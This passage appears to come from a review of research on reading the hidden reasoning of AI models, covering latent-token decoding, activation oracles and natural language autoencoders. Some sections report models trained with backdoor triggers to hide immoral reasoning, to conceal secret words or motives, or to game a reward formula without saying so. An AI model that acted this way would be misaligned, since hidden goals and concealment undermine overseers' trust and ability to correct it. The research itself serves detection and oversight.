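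Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, give the example of Carmen, who takes 10 minutes over a crossword and 5 over a sudoku. One weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, and the model has to work out how long she spent. The written solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. A Coconut model based on GPT-2 got the right answer, and its vectors projected to these tokens:

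| Vector | Highest-scoring token | Others near the top |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the marker that introduces an answer | 3, 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | the marker that ends a text | "whereas" |
| 4 | the marker that introduces an answer | 5, 8 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 |
| 6 | the marker that introduces an answer | 30 |
| 7 | 70 | 74 |

The first six vectors went back into the model as latent tokens, and the seventh is the output it computed after reading the sixth. The numbers 3 and 10 come before 30, 5 and 8 come before 40, and 30 and 40 come before 70. The third vector is hard to interpret, although "plus" is tenth on its list. In general, the researchers rarely found the arithmetic operations in the latent tokens, so a reader has to infer them. Someone who saw these lists without the question would have trouble working out what the model had done.

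The method is also limited to things that have a token of their own. A number that the model splits into several tokens, or an idea with no single word, will not appear on the list in a recognisable form.

### Tasks that need no latent tokens

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the latent tokens mattered. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, each with six latent tokens. The tasks were elementary arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. A typical puzzle states that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus. To conclude that Tom is a zhorpus, the model has to find these statements among many irrelevant ones.

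The researchers cut the latent reasoning short after zero, one, two or more tokens, forced the model to answer, and noted when its answer stopped changing. On the logic puzzles, the latent models needed on average at most 4% of their latent tokens, and in most cases less than 1%. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps on the same puzzles. On arithmetic, the latent models needed between 23% and 69% of their tokens.

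A second test supported the same conclusion. Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every latent token with an average over many problems, which removes information specific to the current problem. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points on the logic puzzles but fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 points on arithmetic.

Yet latent models often do better on these puzzles than models that answer immediately, probably because they train on written solutions that the other models never see. To check this, the researchers trained each model to answer in three ways: immediately, after latent tokens or after written reasoning. On the logic puzzles, Coconut was exactly as accurate with latent tokens as without them, and CODI was within 0.4 points. One of the puzzle sets, PrOntoQA, can even be solved without logic by always moving to the category with the most links, which is also the one the text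 mentions most often.

The latent tokens also did little for arithmetic in these three-way models. They added 5.9 points for one of the four models and changed the others by between −2.4 and +0.9. So the large losses in the earlier test may partly reflect how those models were trained. A model that has only ever answered after latent tokens may rely on them for work it could have learned to do without them.

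### Searching for a known solution

Since the latent tokens made a difference only on arithmetic, Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions only in the arithmetic problems. Reading thousands of lists by eye would be slow and prone to wishful thinking, so they wrote a program to compare the lists with a reference trace, a known correct sequence of steps.

The program works backwards. For Carmen's puzzle, it starts from 70 and looks for 30 and 40 among the ten highest-scoring tokens of the earlier vectors. If it finds 30, it looks for 3 and 10 in the vectors before that one, and it does the same for 40. It counts the trace as found if every number appears before the result it helps produce.

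How often the program succeeds depends heavily on what counts as a success. With Coconut on GPT-2, it found the standard solution in 54% of the problems that the model answered correctly. The figure rose to 65% when the researchers also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when numbers in the question could count as inputs without appearing in any latent token. The other three models reached 65% to 71% under that last rule, but only 8% to 17% without it. Their latent tokens evidently hold the results of steps but seldom the numbers used in them.

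On problems that the models got wrong, the program still found a correct trace 24% to 36% of the time. In one such problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. To find out how much she had at the start, the model should have calculated 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. It added instead of subtracting, so its latent tokens contain 40 and then 140, which was also its answer. The program counted the correct trace as found because 60 appeared further down the list at the answer.

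As a control, the researchers used solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. Even the best of five such random traces turned up in only 2% to 8% of cases, so the ten-token lists don't fit just any solution. But this control is fairly easy to pass, because the numbers in a solution to another problem are mostly unrelated to Carmen's. A harder test would use wrong solutions built from her own numbers, such as 10 × 8 = 80 and 5 × 3 = 15.

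The program did worse on longer problems. For Coconut on GPT-2, it found a trace in 99% of correctly answered two-step problems but only 38% of five-step ones. Some failures came from the search itself. In one problem, the model seems to have added three numbers at once where the reference solution added them in two steps. In another, the latent tokens contained 30 where the solution had 30/100. In a third, 21 was missing, but the lists had 210 and 2100. Dilgren and Wiegreffe think a more flexible search would find more traces, and it probably would. But each rule that loosens the search also makes accidental matches more likely, as it does for decipherers.

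### Decoding without a known solution

An overseer usually wouldn't have a reference trace, especially when the model is making a mistake. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe devised a second method, which involves guessing a step and then changing the question to test the guess.

In the worked example, Ali has won 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals given out. One latent token of a CODI model projects to 17. The program finds two ways to get 17 from the available numbers, 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10. It then edits the question and reads the same latent token again.

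| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Decoded number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits every time. The program used the same procedure to find 22 + 17 = 39 in a later latent token and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, and joined the three steps into a complete solution.

For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found a complete solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. It found solutions less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points, so failing to find one is a sign that the answer may be wrong. Changing the underlying model made little difference for CODI, but Coconut on Llama scored up to 49 points lower than Coconut on GPT-2.

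Some true steps fail a test because the model handles the edited question badly. When the question was changed to give Ali 21 medals instead of 22, the latent tokens correctly gave 16 and 37, but the model answered 367 instead of 370. The method also works only on problems that use a small set of known operations and whose numbers are all different and each fit into a single token. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems met these conditions.

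Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat the steps they decoded as a plausible hypothesis and do not claim that the models use them. They also suspect that latent tokens are this readable because Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions. A model that acquired latent reasoning differently, for instance during its initial training on general text, might not keep its intermediate results close to the vectors for ordinary numbers.

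### Does the answer depend on what researchers can read?

Because the medal test changes the question, it can show that a latent token reflects a calculation, but not that the model uses that token to produce its answer. Lowe and colleagues found the same problem in agents whose messages indicated their own moves even though other agents ignored the messages.

Activation patching is a more direct test. A researcher runs the model on one problem, saves the activation at a latent token, and substitutes it for the corresponding activation while the model works on another problem. If the token supplies an intermediate result, the answer to the second problem should change to the one that follows from the substituted result.

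Another team, which had studied CODI on Llama before Dilgren and Wiegreffe, did this with three-step problems. Vocabulary projection had suggested that the third and fifth latent vectors held the two intermediate results. Accuracy stayed the same when the team replaced one of these vectors with an average from other problems that had the same intermediate result, but dropped when the replacement came from problems with different results. When the team swapped in a vector for a chosen result, the model gave the corresponding answer more often than it did with a random vector, though far from always. This is the best evidence that a readable number in a latent token can affect the answer. But the problems came from only 20 templates, and the model could still work out part of the solution directly from the question.

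Aswal and colleagues asked whether such readable results are related to latent reasoning. They trained a control model in the same stages as Coconut, but filled the latent places with the same fixed tokens for every problem, so nothing passed from the top of the network back to the bottom. Even so, projecting this model's activations at those places revealed correct intermediate results more often than the same method did for CODI. A model trained only on written reasoning also showed some of the alternation between results and other tokens that earlier researchers had taken for a latent notepad. In every model, the match between the order of the latent tokens and the order of the written steps broke down as solutions got longer.

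So a readable 30 does not prove that the model works by feeding vectors back to itself, though the 30 may still be part of the calculation. The control model can also compute at the extra positions, by passing information up through its layers. When the researchers removed those positions, its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 26.4% to 21.4%, and in the version based on Llama it fell from 26.8% to 3.9%. The Llama result is a problem for using removal as a test, because accuracy collapsed even though the fixed tokens had carried no message.

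Aswal's team trained another version of Coconut on a shuffled order of stages, and removing its latent tokens even raised its accuracy on arithmetic from 30.8% to 39.1%. The team therefore used a finer test called causal tracing, which corrupts a run by swapping in a different question, restores the original activations at chosen places, and measures how much of the original output returns. On arithmetic, restoring all the latent tokens together brought back much of the original output for the GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI. Of the Llama versions, only CODI recovered strongly. On ProsQA, restoring the latent tokens had no effect in GPT-2.

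But even there the tokens had some effect. The researchers found the directions in which changing each latent vector most affected the model's error, and exaggerated the vector along them. For Coconut, large exaggerations in these directions changed the answers to logic puzzles much more often than exaggerations in random directions did. Aswal and colleagues conclude that the influence of latent tokens is a matter of degree. They acknowledge that strong interventions can push a model into states it would never reach by itself.

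### A more optimistic reading

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw a much more confident conclusion from models of up to 8 billion parameters, calling the latent tokens faithful, compressed encodings of the reasoning. They trained a linear map to convert latent vectors into the activations a model has at the end of each written step. The converted vectors pointed in much the same direction as the real activations, but the unconverted ones did not. When the team projected the latent vectors onto the vocabulary, the top token matched the written step 38% of the time.

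Their interventions support this less well:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards the correct answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector by one step of calculus-based optimisation | 24.1% |
| Transplant all latent tokens from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

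If the latent tokens held the reasoning, removing them should have changed more than about one answer in nine, and transplanting them should have worked more like transplanting text. The edits that did better used knowledge of the correct answer to choose their direction. They show that the model is sensitive to these vectors, but exploiting that sensitivity doesn't require understanding what the vectors mean. Chang and colleagues give more weight to the direction of the changes, since 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30% of the written ones. But the latent transplants almost never changed the answer, so these shifts are weak evidence that a plan was transferred.

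### Several paths at once?

Latent reasoning is appealing partly because a vector could in principle blend several categories, while a written step has to name one, such as "wumpus". Hao and colleagues suggested that Coconut uses such blends on ProsQA, with an early latent token covering several branches of the puzzle and later ones narrowing the search, as in breadth-first search, where a program explores all the nearest options before going further.

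Later theoretical work by Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe it, shows how a Coconut model could do this. Each category has its own vector, and latent token *i* is the average of the vectors for every category reachable in *i* steps:

eᵢ = (1/|Rᵢ|) Σ v(c), summed over the categories *c* in Rᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the set of reachable categories. If Tom is both a bompus and a lempus, the first latent token would lie halfway between the vectors for those two categories. Zhu's team trained a two-layer model from scratch, and its latent tokens did lie closer to the vectors of reachable categories than to those of unreachable ones.

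The evidence from models that started as ordinary language models looks different. Hao's team reported that the first latent token puts most of its probability on one category and a little on two others. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that the top category was the model's final answer, so the token records an answer the model has already reached. This fits their finding that Coconut needs no latent tokens on ProsQA.

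Aswal's team measured the supposed search pattern by tracking how much probability the models gave to the categories one step away, two steps away and so on. In Coconut, probability gathered on the right branch over successive latent tokens, but the control with fixed tokens showed the same pattern equally well. When the team shuffled Coconut's training stages, the pattern reversed, although the model still fed its vectors back. The pattern therefore seems to come from the training stages rather than the feedback. On arithmetic, the team hardly ever found two different intermediate results in one latent token.

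*The Illusion of Superposition?*, a 2026 paper by Michael Rizvi-Martel, Guillaume Rabusseau and Marius Mosbach, suggests how to reconcile these results. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's summary, it confirms that models trained from scratch to use latent tokens search several branches in parallel on ProsQA, and finds that models adapted from an existing language model do not. A pretrained model has already learned to settle on one next word, and may do the same in its latent tokens. Researchers have studied these adapted models most, and their latent tokens should be easier to decode if each holds one meaning rather than a blend. It is unclear whether models trained from scratch with more than two layers would also search in parallel.

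### Latent tokens that hardly vary

All the latent tokens discussed so far came from models that learned by imitating solutions. Developers usually then train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and might lead a model to use its latent tokens more. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) tested this on chess with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

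The model first learned to write a five-part commentary on a position and then a move. Kshirsagar replaced the first two parts with four latent tokens, and then rewarded the model for legal and strong moves. The share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. To find out whether the latent tokens were responsible, Kshirsagar put other things in their place, both before and after the reinforcement learning:

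| Contents of the four places | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own latent tokens | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector, the same for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the same magnitude | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the places removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

(The 58% comes from a separate run of the same model that scored 61% before.) Random vectors did no harm, so the model can't have been relying on anything specific in its latent tokens. The tokens contained very little specific information anyway, since those from completely different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

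Kshirsagar also tried to read the latent tokens with the Jacobian lens, a variant of vocabulary projection that first estimates how an activation in the middle of the network will affect the final layer. On the model's ordinary written commentary, the lens named the chess piece about to come up 94% of the time, at a layer where plain projection almost never could. On the latent tokens, it produced near-nonsense that was much the same for every board. Because the lens worked so well on text, its failure here is evidence about the latent tokens and not just about the lens.

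The result comes from a single training run and applies to a rather special case. The model still wrote the last three parts of its commentary before it moved, so it had plenty of room to reason in words. It also never played well, matching the move preferred by a strong chess program only 9% or 10% of the time, about as often as a random legal move would, so there may have been little reasoning to find.

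A comparable test on maths gave a different result. Kshirsagar reports that the developers of Switch, an 8-billion-parameter latent reasoner also trained with reinforcement learning, retested it on problems it had solved using its latent steps. Accuracy fell by 9.5 percentage points when they replaced the latent vectors with random ones of the same magnitude, by 19 points when they skipped the latent steps, and by 66.7 points when they replaced the vectors with zeros. The order is similar to that in chess, but the drop with random vectors suggests that Switch did use some of what its latent tokens contained, although it still solved more than 90% of those problems without that content.

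### Recurrent-depth models

Models that loop through their layers have proved harder to read than Coconut or CODI. Wenquan Lu and colleagues (2025) adapted vocabulary projection to the 3.5-billion-parameter looped model that Geiping's team built. Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Lu's team found evidence against orderly, step-by-step reasoning inside the loop, and that the projected words became less meaningful with depth. The model learned from general text and had no written solutions to compress, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect projection to work poorly on such models.

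Researchers can still use the model's states to predict whether its answer will be correct, without knowing what any state means. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, recorded the states over 32 passes through the loop and trained a classifier to make this prediction. They measured its ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The classifier scored nearly 1.0 on simple arithmetic and about 0.8 on short programming problems, and it improved as it saw more passes, up to a point.

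Some of this success could come from recognising easy questions, because the states also carry information about the question. But that can't explain all of it, because Du and colleagues also improved the model's accuracy by using the classifier to choose between several attempts at the same problem. An overseer with such a tool would know that something had probably gone wrong, but wouldn't know what the error was.

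### Probing for a hidden intention

The same approach might detect bad intentions. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) trained a Coconut-style version of GPT-2 on 10,000 short social dilemmas, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee added two trigger tokens, T and O, to some of the prompts. With T alone, the training examples had immoral reasoning but a moral action. With both T and O, the reasoning and action were immoral. With O alone or no trigger, both were moral. As in Coconut, latent tokens gradually replaced the written reasoning.

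The trained model behaved as planned, choosing the moral action more than 91% of the time with no trigger, with T alone and with O alone, but only 12.4% of the time with both. The question was whether anyone could tell from the latent tokens when T had put the model into its dangerous state while it was still behaving well.

Ramjee used a linear probe, which multiplies each number in a latent token *z* by a learned weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability:

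p(dangerous state) = σ(w · z + b)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Ramjee trained the probe to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with O alone, which lead to visibly different actions. Ramjee then tested whether it could distinguish prompts with T alone from prompts with no trigger, where the actions look the same. The probe was right 89.4% of the time when it used the first latent token, and its accuracy fell with every later token, down to 58.3% for the sixth. Guessing would give 50%. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful and then suppressing the plan, and recommends that monitors concentrate on the early latent tokens.

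The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation. In both comparisons, T was present on one side and absent on the other. A probe that had only learned to detect traces of T in the latent tokens would pass the test, and those traces might well fade as the model continued. Ramjee prevented the probe from relying on O, but would have needed another trigger with no effect on behaviour to show that the probe was detecting immoral reasoning rather than an unusual token in the prompt. A bigger practical problem is that a model that developed bad intentions by itself would not come with labelled examples for training the probe.

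### A latent code designed for decoding

The methods so far try to read vectors that nobody designed to be read. In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) instead began by training one network to compress the equations of a written solution into eight vectors of 512 numbers each, and another, the decoder, to turn these vectors back into equations. The pair reproduced 99.1% of new solutions exactly.

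A third model then learned to produce such codes from the question alone. It starts with random noise *ε* and moves in small steps towards a valid code *z*. During training it practises on mixtures of the two,

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + tz

where *t* runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished code. At each point the model learns to predict *z* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the code. To solve a new problem, it takes 20 of these steps, then reads its own finished code and writes the answer. The decoder plays no part in this, but a person can run it on the code to get a full set of equations.

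The researchers counted how often a decoded solution contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. This happened on 46% of questions after the first stage of training and 48.6% after the second, compared with 38.5% for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut. These figures are lower than Dilgren and Wiegreffe's because this test also covered wrong answers and allowed only the highest-scoring token from each latent vector. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, since only that model had a decoder made for the purpose.

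They tested whether the model's answer depended on its code by making a twin of each question with one number changed. They gave the model the original question with its code for the twin, and checked which one it answered. When they swapped written reasoning in the same way, the model answered the twin 97% of the time. With swapped codes, the new model answered the twin 40% of the time after the first stage of training and 37% after the second, compared with 32% for CODI and 7% for Coconut. The new model's rates were lower than 97% partly because it could not solve some of the twins. Among pairs where it could solve both questions, it answered the twin 91% of the time after the first stage and 76% after the second. So the second stage, which made the model more accurate, also seems to have made it somewhat less dependent on its code.

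These models had between 500 million and 3 billion parameters and did only arithmetic, where equations leave the decoder little room to embellish. The decoder can also write the solution in ordinary English, but only if it sees the question, which supplies the people, objects and units that the code leaves out. The decoder writes the equations one token at a time, and Ouali and colleagues point out that it can turn a slightly faulty code into a well-formed solution. In one version of the model, the decoded solutions ended in the right answer 62.6% of the time, while the model answered correctly 59.1% of the time, so in some cases a reader would see a correct solution to a problem that the model had got wrong.

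## Can a trained translator put activations into words?

A trained translator can describe an activation in fluent English and often gets the general subject right, but many of the details are false. Vocabulary projection yields only a list of single tokens, so researchers have trained language models to take an activation as input and write sentences about it. Activation oracles answer questions about an activation. Natural language autoencoders write a free-form description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from it. Nearly all the tests so far used activations from models reading or writing ordinary text, not latent tokens.

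### Learning from questions with known answers

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended an earlier method called LatentQA, in which a language model learns to answer questions about activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a placeholder and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at the placeholder:

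h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

The division and multiplication give *v* the same length as *h*, so activations of any size can go in.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some come from conversations in which a model was told to behave in a certain way, for instance like a pirate, and the oracle must describe the behaviour from the activations. Others are yes/no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These examples need no human labels.

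The researchers then tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to conceal information. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 each gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. On another task, where a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, the oracle scored 59% and the best such earlier method scored 52%. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models fine-tuned in this way.

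Oracles also give wrong answers confidently, since their training doesn't reward expressing uncertainty. Their accuracy can depend heavily on how deep in the network the activation comes from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that one oracle answered 41% of secret-word questions correctly from activations three-quarters of the way through the network, but 6% from activations halfway through, although its training included both.

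### Is the oracle reading the activation or guessing?

Suppose a model reads a sentence about the United States, and a researcher asks the translator which currency the activation relates to. The translator only has to recover the words "United States" to answer "dollar" from its own knowledge, so the researcher can't tell from the answer whether the first model knows the currency.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, showed that an established test had this flaw. They gave an ordinary model the input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3, the ordinary model was right 64% of the time on average, the same as a LatentQA translator. With Ministral, it was right 68% of the time, compared with 61% for the translator. The researchers also trained a program to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations.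 An ordinary model that saw only the rebuilt text matched or beat the translator on four of the six kinds of question.

The researchers then invented people with made-up attributes, such as favourite foods and sports, and taught these facts to the target model but not to the translator. The target model had learned the facts, but the translator got none of them right. When the researchers taught only the translator, its answers matched the invented facts between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Each question had few possible answers, so some of these matches were probably lucky guesses. Either way, the translator could not have got the facts from the target model's activations, because the target model didn't know them.

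Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of this test, since the original data were not public. The target model's input was only "My name is" and a fictional name, and the oracle had to answer questions about that person. For open models, the oracles' accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to 14% with the full training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, a small Anthropic model, the oracle's accuracy was 35%. A name alone doesn't reveal a fictional person's favourite food, so the oracles were getting some information from the activations that was not in the input. The target models answered over 80% of such questions when asked directly, so the oracles still missed most of the information those models had learned, though some of it may not have been present in the activations.

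So the objection applies more to particular tests than to oracles in general. But guessing from reconstructed text remains a practical problem, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists it among the reasons that oracles are hard to evaluate.

### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

An oracle needs training questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that doesn't need such questions. The Anthropic team trained two modified copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

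Neither copy can do this at first, so the researchers start by training both on examples. They cut off passages of text at random points and record the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 reads each passage and writes four or five short notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" there. Claude never sees the activations, so its notes are educated guesses based on the text. The verbalizer learns to produce these notes from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the notes.

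The main training then repeats these steps on new activations:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes several alternative descriptions.
2. The reconstructor reads each description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation.
3. Each description earns a higher reward the closer *ĥ* is to *h*. In its basic form the reward is −|h − ĥ|².
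4. Reinforcement learning makes the better descriptions more likely, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions to make better estimates.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The preparatory training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

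The reward doesn't depend on whether the text is readable English. In early experiments without the preparatory notes, some runs produced garbled text even as their scores rose. The notes give the verbalizer a readable style to start from, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from it.

### What the descriptions revealed

The team tested the descriptions on five tasks with known answers, some of which involved user traits that could be inferred from the conversation. Scores generally improved with training, though sometimes only a little. On one classification task, the system for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so these tests are open to the same objection as the early oracle tests. The team used the tests mainly to compare stages of training.

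A case from the development of Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. The descriptions did not state the cause, so the researchers had to infer it from them. They suspected that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, and they later found such data. Like the tripod tablet, the data were evidence that had not been used to produce the reading.

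Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also describes an auditing game, in which an AI agent had to find the common motive behind a target model's odd behaviours. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study. According to the documents, the study found that the models used to score AI answers have odd preferences, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to satisfy these supposed preferences and conceal that it was doing so. The paper reports that agents with descriptions of the target's activations, but no access to its training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools.

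Part of this answer could have come from the translator itself rather than the activation. The researchers trained the translator on general text, but both of its halves began as copies of the target and so already contained the fictitious study. This doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what a particular activation contains. The activation still seems to have mattered, since descriptions from translators trained at a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not the general idea behind them.

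Anthropic has also used the descriptions to look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. On a test of destructive actions during coding, the descriptions suggested this suspicion 16% of the time, although the model never expressed it. On real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data, the rate was below 1%. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the results would be the same if the activations recorded only how artificial a prompt looked. The experiments show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and real use, but not that the difference is a belief about being tested.

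### Changing behaviour by editing a description

The reconstructor makes it possible to edit an activation in English. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit with a mouse, along with related words such as "carrots", and had the reconstructor convert both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's real activation:

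Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)  and  h → h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. It might also have worked simply by making the word "mouse" more likely.

A second experiment ruled out that explanation. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at one token, then added the resulting difference to the activations there. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind, even though this edit did not spell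 out the new behaviour. But the set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the model's original preference for even numbers through Anthropic's public service.

They interpret the result as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the added vector acts like a new instruction to the model that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the activation affects the model's choice, but not whether the activation encodes a belief, a copy of the instructions or something else.

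The edits are good evidence that the reconstructor gives words their ordinary meanings. If the two models had developed a private code in which "mouse" meant something else, writing "mouse" would not have produced mice. But a researcher could make the same kind of edit to a false description, so a successful edit doesn't show that the original description was true.

### How much of the text is false?

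Some false statements are easy to catch because they concern the input. One description of the couplet quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the text. A description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention.

The researchers used a language model to check such claims for Opus 4.6. Zhang and Turner report in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that 64% of claims about general themes were plausible, but only 28% of those that named a person or thing and 24% of those about details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes rather than relying on single statements. They also tried deleting claims one at a time. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false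 ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

These checks work because a person can compare the description with the input. A claim about a hidden plan can't be checked against the input, and nobody knows whether translators make up plans as often as they make up quotations.

### Why a good reconstruction is not enough

Imagine a verbalizer that writes "dog" wherever it should write "treaty" and "treaty" wherever it should write "dog". If the reconstructor swaps the words back before it works out the activation, the reconstruction is unchanged, and so is the score. A person would still read about dogs in every description of a treaty. Denamganaï proves this for any consistent exchange of texts, σ. The verbalizer applies σ, the reconstructor undoes it, and the round trip as a whole remains the same:

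(R ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ V) = R ∘ V

*V* is the verbalizer and *R* the reconstructor. No score that depends only on the round trip can distinguish the two systems.

Back-translation has the same weakness, and in the experiment by Levy and colleagues the shared photos favoured the right pairing. For natural language autoencoders, Claude's notes and the penalty for drifting from them provide the corresponding link to ordinary English.

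Anthropic's systems seem unlikely to rely entirely on a private code. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor evidently relied on something that survives ordinary translation. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes a related check, which scores the text with a second reconstructor not trained alongside the verbalizer.

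A more realistic danger is that the text contains enough true clues to identify an activation, along with many made-up details. The phrase "the man with the martini" can identify the right guest at a party even if he is drinking water. Šekrst and Geld base their argument on this difference between identifying something and describing it correctly.

Zhang and Turner trained two translators for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained one in the usual way and the other with deliberately false preparatory notes. In one of these notes, Claude wrote that a kind of Latin American textile came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

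| Preparatory notes | Reconstruction score | Plausible claims before main training | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's best guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The false notes usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of the result. A translator trained only on the notes about the last token reached 0.67. The false statements may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

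The same researchers tried adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every note. The main training removed the sentence completely within 100 rounds, because it took up space and was the same for every activation. Training for reconstruction therefore removes text that carries no information, but it doesn't correct false text that carries some.

It isn't clear whether this training generally makes descriptions less truthful. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's systems, but the share of plausible claims fell by almost two-thirds in Zhang and Turner's ordinary translator. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour in three families of open models, but also contained more unsupported details. They limited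 the increase in unsupported details by using descriptions to distinguish between whole distributions of possible activations, not just single points.

### Can a reader tell a true account from a false one?

Denamganaï tested what an overseer could learn from the published translators for two open models, a Qwen and a Gemma. For each of about 95 real conversations, a language model wrote a short, true account of one aspect and up to eight false versions, each with one or two claims changed. In one false version, an adventure about "reality-shifting" became one about time travel. Another language model then read the translator's description of a single activation near the end of the conversation and chose the account that fitted it best.

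With Qwen, this judge ranked the true account above a rival 86% of the time when the rivals were about other conversations, and 62% of the time when they were false versions of the same account. Given a description from the wrong conversation, it still ranked the true account above a false version 56% of the time, because the wording sometimes revealed which account was true. The right description therefore closed only about 12% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. The figure was about 25% for Gemma and above 90% for a judge that read the conversation itself.

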